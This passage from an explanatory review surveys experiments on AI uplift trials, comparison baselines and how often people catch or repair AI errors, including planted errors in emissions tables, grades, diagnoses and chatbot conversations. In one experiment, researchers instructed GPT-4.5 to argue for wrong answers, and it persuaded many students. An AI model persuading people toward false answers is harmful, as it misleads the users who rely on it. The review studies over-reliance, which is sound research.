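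Records also help to show whether the comparison group worked without AI. Search engines now include AI, and participants can use a chatbot at home. Paskov's interviewees suggested lending people restricted laptops, or letting them admit after the study, without penalty, that they had broken the rules. If AI helps and some of the comparison group secretly use it, the trial will understate the uplift.

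### Randomising by task or by person

Researchers can randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI, or assign each person to one condition throughout. Randomising by task compares people with themselves, so differences in skill cancel out and the trial needs fewer people. But people who switch between conditions may carry habits or ideas from the AI into tasks done without it. Randomising by person avoids this and allows time for checking habits to form or fade. Where colleagues share work, assigning whole teams may be better.

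Telling repair from acceptance takes a large sample because the trial must test whether the effect of AI differs between cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. According to the guidelines' estimate, testing a difference between effects takes about four times the sample needed to test one average effect.

### METR's late-2025 trial

A correctly randomised trial can still fail if people won't work without AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began a trial in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. Ten of them had taken part in its early-2025 trial, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI. Developers described the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The developers then recorded how long each task took, for a total of more than 800 tasks.

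METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% decrease, with an interval from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR's main concern was that the figures were biased.

Some developers declined to take part in METR's trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial was therefore missing people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time.

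Random assignment can't correct for this, because the developers chose which tasks to submit beforehand. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on the tasks they withhold, and that the withheld tasks would take up a fifth of their working time without AI. The true saving is 14%, but the trial would measure 5%.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, so it was unclear how many hours to count. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the speed-up and that the data were only very weak evidence of its size. That seems right, because the known biases mostly point towards a larger saving but the data don't show how much larger.

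Even with full cooperation, the trial could not have separated repair from acceptance. Its outcome measure was time, though some developers said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. It also had no group in which the AI did the tasks alone.

METR listed six other approaches. Shorter, better-paid experiments are probably the simplest remedy for refusals, since they should persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Assigning each developer to one condition would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would make the estimate less precise, and even more people might refuse to join if they had to give up AI completely. Observing developers at work avoids both refusals and withheld tasks, but doesn't show how they would have done without AI. Questionnaires have the same weakness, and METR had already found that developers' own estimates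 of their speed-up can be quite unreliable.

The two remaining approaches are fixed tasks, which METR would choose itself, and evaluations of AI agents working alone. Together they are best suited to measuring repair, because developers could not withhold hard tasks, auditors could list known faults in advance, and the agents' solo attempts would supply the model-alone group. But the trial would be less realistic. Developers know their own projects well, and that knowledge may let them notice an AI's mistakes, so a trial on unfamiliar code could understate how much they correct.

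*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes dropping the group without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes an unaided person, then time people doing it with the latest AI. Fifty tasks averaging an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model. Nobody would have to give up AI, but errors in the estimates would distort the measured speed-up. If a task that would take 40 hours is estimated at 80, the speed-up looks twice as large as it is.

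### Why the baseline decides the headline

The same experiment can support opposite conclusions, depending on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks from a single study, with the same design and an equally accurate AI in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Against people alone | Against the better of the two |
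|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

With the hotel reviews, people were much more accurate when they used AI, but less accurate than the AI alone. Measuring only how much AI improved people's accuracy would make it seem more useful for the reviews than for the birds. But the birds were the only case where people and the AI together did better than either did alone.

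The wider literature shows the same split. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

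*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the three researchers' earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments narrowed the second gap to −0.20.

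Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can say whether users improved on the AI's work or made it worse. The experiments that did measure the AI alone may not be typical, and the checks on the AI agents' work were small. The averages also cover very different experiments, so they are a poor guide to any particular use of AI.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A firm choosing whether to give its staff an AI tool needs to compare staff who have the tool with staff who use only their current tools, which may already include some AI. As one of Paskov's interviewees pointed out, programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. A firm choosing whether to keep a human reviewer needs to compare the reviewed work with the model's unreviewed work. Where the law requires a person to decide, using the model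 alone isn't an option, but comparing against its score still shows how much the person contributes.

### Questions to ask about an uplift claim

The guidelines suggest testing a claim by trying to put it in one sentence that names the people and tasks, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison and the period. Some further questions help to show how much of the benefit depends on users correcting the model:

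- What tools did the comparison group have, and did anyone check whether they used AI?
- How well did the same version of the model do alone on the same tasks?
- How did people do on the tasks where the model was wrong?
- Were the errors natural or planted, and were they as frequent as in real use?
- Who looked for errors in the finished work, and did they know which group it came from?
- What did participants lose if they missed an error?
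- Which people or tasks are missing because someone did not want to work without AI?

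## How often users catch errors in an answer they are shown

In recent experiments, people shown preset answers with known errors caught from about a fifth to four-fifths of the errors. Much of the variation seems to come from the kind of error and whether people could have found the right answer themselves.

### Errors you can see and errors you have to understand

The largest of these experiments used a task much like Ruth's. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten greenhouse gas emissions tables from company reports. Each table came with one figure, such as a company's emissions of a certain type in 2020, supposedly extracted by an AI. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen all the figures, and modelled the planted errors on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project.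 The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of them wrong, and only these seven counted towards the main results.

Participants caught the planted error 82% of the time when it was a slip in the digits, and about 77% of the time when the figure came from the wrong cell of the table and so belonged to another year or type of emissions. They caught it only 31% of the time when they had to understand the definitions in the instructions, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. These definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen.

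Even more participants misjudged a correct figure from a BlackBerry table, which only 21% accepted. To see that it was right, they had to know that emissions from purchased electricity can be counted in two ways. People who do not understand a rule can therefore accept wrong figures and reject correct ones.

The experiment used few tables, so these rates partly reflect how hard each table was to read, but the gap between 82% and 31% is large. If a model rarely miscopied digits but sometimes misapplied definitions, most of its errors would be the kind users are worst at catching.

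Doctors did about as badly with errors in written messages. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual mistake or an omission serious enough to put the patient at risk. For each of these, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with the error properly, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Three-quarters of the doctors still considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

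Users may miss errors partly because the answers are well written. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent wording and the presence of citations strongly shape how people evaluate a model's answers, and can hide factual mistakes. An omission is also harder to notice than a wrong number, because nothing on the page looks odd and a doctor has to think of what should be there.

### Wrong marks with the right answers in view

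Users don't miss errors only because they are hard to spot. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one student's five answers, which already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which answers were right. In half the cases, four were right and the fair mark was 8, and in the other half, one was right and the fair mark was 2, so the suggested mark was always three points too low or too high. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grading system.

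Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away. When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers were 1.39 points away on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. When it was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference.

The study's headline figure, a 22% larger gap under the AI label, comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%.

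Either way, the label accounts for the smaller part of the problem. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers left nearly half of the error in place, though they could find the fair mark by counting the right answers and multiplying by two. Every group saw a suggested mark, so the experiment does not show how teachers would have marked the same work without one. Some may have had their own reasons for giving a 6 or a 7. But any suggested mark, from a person or a machine, seems likely to pull the final mark towards it.

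It is less clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities, and attributed more than half of the effect to how able and responsible the AI seemed. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Two things weaken this explanation. Teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark, so some may have rated the AI highly to justify having followed it. They also rated the AI well below the colleague on average, for harsh marks as well as lenient ones.

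### Experts who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that comes closer to ordinary chatbot use, because doctors could choose whether to consult the chatbot. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

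| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages combine clean and flawed cases. If the second group did as well as the first on its three clean cases, it must have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones. The wrong recommendations would then have misled doctors in a minority of flawed cases, though still far too many.

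The 62% does not exactly measure how often doctors caught the error. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, so some of the correct diagnoses may have come from doctors who never saw the error. The comparison group received good advice, while the other group went without it in half the cases. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and only the harm is over-reliance. Separating the two would have required a third group of doctors working without a chatbot, which the trial did not have.

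Experience helps people reject wrong advice, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

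| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Someone who tested these groups only with a reliable AI would therefore conclude, wrongly, that experience hardly matters.

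Education and confidence with technology are distinct from experience at the task. Monash Business School reports that the Greek teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology.

Planted errors were common in all these experiments, ranging from 22% of the drafted messages to all of the marks the teachers saw. Because of this, the same people would probably catch a smaller share of the errors where errors are rare.

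### Why the court assistant's errors were easier to catch

The law students who reviewed debt-collection cases did much better, catching most of the AI assistant's mistakes. Judging by the accuracy Worledge and colleagues report for each requirement, the assistant gave roughly 100 wrong recommendations across about 1,400 decisions, so this result is based on more than a handful of errors.

One likely reason is that the students could do the task without help. Unaided students were right 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the requirement. Even on the decisions the assistant got wrong, unaided students tended to do slightly better than students who saw its advice. Most of the assistant's mistakes were therefore on questions a trained reader could answer from the file. Students could get these right without being suspicious of the AI, as long as they still read the file.

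The assistant also made its recommendations quick to check. It divided each legal requirement into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the complaint gave the date of the debtor's last payment. It quoted the relevant passage with each recommendation, and users could open the original page with that passage highlighted. The software discarded any quotation it could not find in the file, so it could not show an invented one. Case files averaged about 55 pages, so a reader without these links might have to search many pages for one date.

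The students also worked under good conditions. They had 80 minutes of training, a checklist, printed reference material and up to 10 minutes per case, while the court's own staff spend about four. Worledge and colleagues did not test a version of the assistant without quotations, so their results don't show how much of the success came from the quotations and how much from the training, the time or the task itself.

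The assistant also helped students find faults in the filings. In 18 of the reviews, the creditor's request was inconsistent with its original complaint, for instance because it asked for more money. Unaided students rejected 11 of these requests, and students with the assistant rejected 17. Checking one document against another resembles the emissions task, in which people were good at spotting a wrong number when they could also see the right one.

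A quotation probably helps less when the assistant has overlooked something. If the relevant passage is on page 40 and the assistant quotes page 12, the link takes the reader to the wrong page. A quotation also helps only the readers who look at it. For everyone else, *Plausibility as Failure* suggests, it may only make the answer seem more reliable.

Explanations that come without evidence are less useful for catching errors. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with advice from an AI. Adding explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made students more willing to follow the advice, good or bad. With effects of this size, explanations raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about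 52% of the time. A developer could therefore add explanations, see better overall results and not notice that users were catching fewer errors.

### When rejecting the answer is not enough

People who can't do the task alone gain little from doubting the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows this on the 122 questions where its model had the lowest confidence. The questions ranged from fact-finding and logic puzzles to judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one condition, 46 raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

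| | Model's answer right (46 questions) | Model's answer wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy with two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Raters who chose one of the candidates | 77% | 61% |

The differences in accuracy are the 17.4 and 5.3 points mentioned earlier, and the 5.3-point difference is not statistically significant. Raters had some ability to tell when the model's main answer was wrong, since they chose one of its candidates somewhat less often in those cases, but they still chose one in 61% of them.

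This doesn't mean that they made a mistake 61% of the time, because the model's second candidate was sometimes right. Raters who chose a candidate on these questions were correct in 22% of cases. Raters who rejected both candidates did only a little better, at 28.9%. They had detected the model's error, but more than two-thirds of the time they failed to repair it. The court reviewers had a much easier task, because a student who rejected a wrong yes-or-no recommendation automatically had the right answer.

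The researchers also examined the questions to see which wrong suggestions had misled people. On 18 questions, both suggested answers were wrong but most raters still found the correct one. On 15 others, most unaided raters were right, but most of those shown two wrong suggestions were not. The researchers concluded that the difference depended on how much effort checking took. People often overcame a wrong suggestion if it was close to the truth and easy to look up. They tended to accept wrong suggestions on tedious puzzles, where doing so saved a lot of work, and on matters of taste, such as which caption is funniest.

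Near misses, such as a number that is off by one, are common among the failures of the strongest models. They may give a reader little reason to check the answer but be easy to correct once the reader does. This interpretation was made after the fact and is based on few questions.

Shi and colleagues tested similar lists on many more items and found that accuracy fell where the model was wrong. The small gain here may therefore be due to the choice of questions or to chance.

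### Attitude, effort, pay and earlier mistakes

A week before the task, 1,230 of Beck and colleagues' participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted accuracy better than age or other demographic characteristics did.

The experiment does not show that sceptics are better at telling right figures from wrong ones, so it does not establish that employers should choose them as reviewers. Sceptics rejected more of the wrong figures, but they also rejected more of the correct ones. People who reject a lot had an advantage in this experiment because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. Suppose one reviewer rejects 10 percentage points more of the wrong figures than another, and also 10 points more of the right ones. With four wrong figures in seven, this raises accuracy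 by about 1.4 points. If only one figure in ten is wrong, the same difference lowers accuracy by 8 points. Scepticism may still be worth having where a missed error does great harm.

The effort of making a correction matters in a similar way. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The extra step made people less likely to mark figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the other group). For a firm that cares mostly about missed errors, the additional misses are a drawback of asking reviewers to type in corrections.

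Beck and colleagues found that offering a bonus for accuracy made no measurable difference. They paid everyone £1.95 and promised half the participants another £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. This was a weak test, since nine out of ten people would get no bonus. More money would also not have helped participants who did not understand the definitions.

Surprisingly, three wrong figures in a row at the start did not make people more careful afterwards, possibly because participants had to notice the errors themselves. Anyone who missed them would have thought the AI was doing well.

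People respond to errors they know about, but not very strongly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group, and participants saw a summary of the results. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

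| Failures in ten attempts | Value of a try at the same success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The middle column shows what a try is worth if the tool keeps succeeding as often as it did in the demonstration. That value fell by 20 cents from the best tool to the worst, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so they may have bid cautiously because they doubted their own skill.

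Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference between average bids after a tool failed on easy diagrams (23 cents) and after it failed on hard ones (25 cents). They had expected easy failures to discourage people more, since a tool that fails at simple things seems less predictable. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not the ability to catch its errors, but it gives some reason to doubt that a surprising mistake on a simple task will make users more alert to errors.

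People also seem to defer more to an AI when they see its suggestion before forming their own judgement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research that found this in both doctors and members of the public. Most of the experiments described here showed people the AI's answer first, as does most software.

### Not looking, not seeing and deferring

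An error can go uncorrected for different reasons. Tom never compared his figures with the official tables. Someone else might compare them and miss the difference. A third person might notice that the wage figure looks odd but assume that the model is right and leave it in. All three send the same brief to the client, so the final text does not show why the error remained.

People can look at an error without noticing it, so tracking where they look does not show how often they catch errors. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), on why people miss AI edits to images, reviews older research on this problem. In a well-known experiment, about half of the observers who were busy counting failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. In another, expert radiologists looked directly at an out-of-place object in a scan and did not report it.

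What an experiment can tell apart depends on what the researchers record besides the final answer.

| Experiment | Other evidence about the user | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions figures | Time on each screen | Skipping a figure and studying it |
| Teachers' marks | Random labels, and opinions of the grader afterwards | The effect of the source and the effect of the mark itself |
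| Doctors' diagnoses | Whether they consulted the chatbot | Never seeing the advice and following it |
| Drafted replies to patients | Edits to each draft | Sending a draft untouched and editing it without fixing the error |
| Court review | Time and confidence for each requirement | Skipping a requirement and studying it |
| Two candidate answers | Confidence in each answer | Following a suggestion with confidence and following it with doubts |

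None of these experiments separates all three causes, but some results make one cause more likely than another. In the emissions task, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. They also caught most of the digit errors, which they could not have done without looking at the table. So most people who missed the definition errors had probably looked at the table but not understood what they saw.

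The drafted replies suggest that doctors missed errors in different ways. Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. Since 13 to 15 doctors left each error in, between four and eight must have edited the draft without properly fixing the error. Those who sent it unedited may have read it closely and found nothing to change, or hardly read it.

Deferring is the most likely explanation for the AI label's effect on the teachers. A teacher who never looked at the student's answers could not know whether a 5 was too harsh or too lenient, so if the label had simply made teachers check less, it should have increased the error in both cases. It did so only for harsh marks. This argument depends on the label's effect really differing between harsh and lenient marks, and a significant result for one but not the other is only weak evidence of that.

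A better experiment would record, in order, the user's own answer before seeing the AI's, whether they opened the source, how likely they thought it was that the AI was wrong, and what they finally decided. This would show whether users who accepted a wrong answer never opened the source, opened it but missed the error and still felt sure of the answer, or thought the answer was probably wrong and deferred to the AI anyway. But asking people whether an answer might be wrong reminds them to check it, so researchers should ask only some participants and compare their catch rate with everyone else's.

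Asking people afterwards how the AI affected them is a poor substitute for measuring whether they caught its errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 medical students who worked on diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved overall, with 65 students doing better and 26 doing worse. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether their answers had improved.

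## Whether conversation lets users repair errors

Users have more ways to repair an error in a conversation than with a fixed answer, but the model also has more opportunities to persuade them to accept one.

### How repair works over several turns

Suppose Ruth's next brief has to explain why average pay in one region jumped 6% in a month. The model's first answer is a shortage of workers. Ruth doubts this because she has seen no sign of a shortage, and she adds that the region's largest employer pays its annual bonuses that month. Its second answer is that statistical offices often publish pay figures both with and without bonuses. Ruth looks up the figures without bonuses and finds that they barely moved.

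Ruth challenged a step, supplied a missing fact and checked the new answer against a source. Explaining the jump took both her knowledge of the bonuses, since the model had no information about the employer, and the second series, which the model could supply but she didn't know about.

If Ruth had mentioned the bonuses in her first message, the model might have given the right explanation immediately, with no error for her to notice. Getting a better answer by asking well is called *elicitation*. It is a real contribution by the user, but it differs from error detection and does not protect someone who receives a convincing wrong answer.

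Some follow-up prompts help users catch errors more than others. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave participants sample prompts for questioning ChatGPT's answers, including "I think you are wrong. Try again." That prompt contains no new information, so the model may change its answer only because the user objected. Another sample prompt asked for supporting sources, which the user can check.

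Supplying facts late can also make a model less accurate. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on coding, mathematics and other tasks. Accuracy fell by 36 percentage points on average when the same task arrived in pieces over several turns. A clarifying exchange that didn't change the task lowered accuracy by another 4 points. However, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 85% or above in all multi-turn coding tests, so some recent models handle this much better, at least in code.

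Longer conversations tend to have worse outcomes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalyses 399 conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people answered factual questions with a model's help. Users sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably take more messages, so this pattern could appear even if every message helped.

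### Gains where the model usually failed

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann reanalysed the *ChatBench* data to see whether people gain anything from a model beyond the answers it gets right on its own. The data cover 667 people, 396 questions and 11,008 answers. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine more with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, assigned at random.

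People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama raised it by 16, after allowing for differences between people and between questions. Participants always worked alone before working with the AI, but practice doesn't seem to explain the gains. Some participants answered two sets of questions alone first, and they did slightly worse on the second set.

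Riedl and Weidmann then divided the questions by whether the model alone got them right more than half the time. People did better with the AI on both kinds. By the study's estimates, someone with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly alone would have about an 80% chance with the AI if the model could usually solve it, and about a 69% chance if it usually could not. If people had only been copying the model's answers, they should have gained nothing on the questions it usually could not solve.

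Riedl and Weidmann conclude that the gains on hard questions in *ChatBench* come from the back-and-forth of conversation. In contrast, fixed advice lowered accuracy on every item the AI got wrong, across 65,840 answers in the experiment that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) first reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*.

### Solo and collaborative ability

If conversation matters this much, some people may be better at it than others. To find out, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. The chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when ability is two units higher.

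Riedl and Weidmann's model estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. It also estimates two difficulties for each question, since a question that is hard for a person alone may be easy with a chatbot. Three solo questions are too few to measure one person's ability precisely, so the model pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. Riedl and Weidmann therefore draw conclusions about the whole group, not individuals.

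Solo ability and collaborative ability appear to differ. The model with two abilities predicted answers left out of the fitting better than a model with one, and the difference was about five times the margin of error. The correlation between the abilities was only 0.34, where 1 would mean that solo ability perfectly predicts collaborative ability. People who did poorly alone gained the most from the AI, partly because they had more room to improve.

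The size of the difference is less certain. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, solo ability and ability with AI had a correlation of 0.64 (plausible range 0.48 to 0.79). Solo ability on two different sets of questions had a correlation of 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98). A model with two abilities still fitted this group's data better than a model with one, but working with AI may be a less separate skill than the correlation of 0.34 suggests.

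Collaborative ability is also much broader than catching errors, since it includes wording the question, asking for clarification and deciding whether to accept the reply. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model score users' messages for signs that they were considering what information the AI had, such as supplying missing details or asking whether it could be wrong. Users with higher scores did better with the AI but not reliably better alone.

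Part of this skill may simply be taking the trouble to type in the whole question. The *ChatBench* website disabled copying and pasting, so users had to retype each question or put it in their own words, and the AI's replies were better when the wording stayed close to the original. The link between users' scores and the quality of the replies remained after Riedl and Weidmann allowed for wording and effort. But nobody randomly assigned people to think about what the AI knew, so thinking about this may not be what improved the replies.

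### How many of the gains were repairs

The argument that conversation repairs errors depends on what "could not solve alone" means. The 71% and 39% figures come from the tests in which models could answer only with a letter. The models were far more accurate when they could work through a problem first, as they could in the chats. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% when limited to a letter and 85% when it could reply freely.

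| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 71% | 39% |
| Model alone, free reply | 87% | 64% |
| People who went straight to the model | 78% | 69% |

(The last two rows average the results that Chang and colleagues report for each subject, weighted by the number of questions.)

With free replies as the baseline, people using GPT-4o did 9 points worse than the model alone, instead of 7 points better. People using Llama still did better than Llama alone, but by 5 points instead of 30. In an ordinary chat, the model could probably solve many of the questions that Riedl and Weidmann classed as unsolvable for it, so people could have gained on those questions by accepting a right answer.

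Riedl and Weidmann also ran a stricter test on the free-reply scores, looking at cases where the person and the model would each probably have been wrong alone. In these cases, people with AI did 4.6 points better (plausible range 0.9 to 8.1) than if they had always followed whichever of the two was more accurate on the question. People whose collaborative skill was one standard deviation above average beat the oracle ceiling by 7 points, though the range runs from 0.2 to 13.5. This is reasonable evidence that conversation sometimes produces an answer neither side had, but the effect is much smaller than the headline gains.

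Even these gains may not come from users noticing errors. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations where the user ended up right on a question that the model, replying freely, had answered correctly less than 10% of the time on its own. In 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o, and 43% with Llama, the model had given the user the right answer. The model's answer improved during the chat in only about 10% of them, so in most of the others it was probably right from its first answer. Better wording or luck would explain that without any repair.

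In the other half of these conversations, the user answered correctly even though the model never did. Some users may have spotted a mistake in the model's reasoning and corrected it. Others may have already known the answer or guessed, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Errors are also easier to notice in multiple-choice questions than when Ruth writes a brief, because a user whose chatbot calculates 12 when the options are 8, 10, 14 and 16 knows that something has gone wrong.

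Most of the improvement seems to have come from users accepting the AI's right answers. Among people who first answered alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after they used the AI, and 10% of right answers became wrong. In a pilot on mathematics questions, Chang and colleagues found 66 cases where someone replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and in 63 of them the AI had given the new answer. Accepting a right answer can take judgement, but these users were correcting their own errors, not the AI's.

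The contrast with fixed advice is also weaker than it looks. Everyone in the fixed-advice experiment saw a wrong answer on the items where the advice was wrong, but the model gave some *ChatBench* users the right answer to questions it usually gets wrong. A fairer comparison would sort the conversations by the answer the model gave each person.

Wrong advice could also do more damage in the fixed-advice experiment, because most people would have been right without it. On the items the AI got wrong, people working alone were right about 81% of the time for book reviews, 86% for beer reviews and 59% for logic questions, as calculated from the published oracle ceilings. *ChatBench* participants were right only 55.5% of the time alone, so AI help had more room to raise their accuracy and less room to lower it. The fixed advice also came from programs trained for each task, not from a chatbot.

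### Conversation against fixed answers in the same experiment

A single experiment that compares conversation with fixed answers avoids most of these problems. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They randomly assigned 420 students to discuss questions with GPT-4.5 or to see a one-line hint that named an answer without giving a reason. The questions covered science, logic and probability, and each had two options. Students first answered alone. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, right or wrong.

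On the first four questions, some students never learned whether the AI had been right. These are the results for those students when the AI disagreed with them:

| | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |

Conversation made students more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, but the increase was far larger when it was right. The rates of keeping right answers and switching to right advice add up to 1.33 for conversation and 0.93 for hints, where a sum of 1 means students could not tell who was right. At these rates, conversation would leave students with more right answers than hints if the AI was right in more than about 22% of disagreements.

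This supports Riedl and Weidmann's view that conversation helps people judge an answer, but it also shows that conversation can make a wrong AI more persuasive. For the fifth question, Jones and colleagues used the one each student had previously answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and had the AI argue for the wrong option. The AI changed the minds of 42% of students through conversation and 17% through a hint. Among students who had received no feedback, an AI that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still persuaded 48% in conversation.

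Conversation did not help students who knew little about the question. In two earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues used questions on which students' average confidence was just over 20%. The AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. In the first of these, 51% of students were right before the conversation and 47% afterwards. Without some knowledge to test an argument against, a student may find a good explanation of a wrong answer as convincing as a good explanation of a right one.

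An ordinary chatbot might correct a wrong answer when a user challenges it, but the researchers had told this model which side to take, so students couldn't rely on it to do so. The hints also gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether students benefited from the conversation itself or would have done as well reading a written explanation.

Two other experiments gave the comparison group more than just an answer, and neither found that conversation helped people catch errors. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) had 306 people decide whether to approve loans with advice from an AI. Some could explore the reasons for the advice on a dashboard, and others could ask about them in a chat. Both groups relied too much on the AI, and a chat powered by a language model made this worse. The researchers suggest that explanations gave people a false sense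 that they understood the system.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately flawed model. Half could ask a chatbot about the model's predictions, and half had a fixed list of questions and answers. On average, participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model, so people corrected some of its errors. The two groups did about equally well, but the study was small and participants made only modest use of either kind of help.

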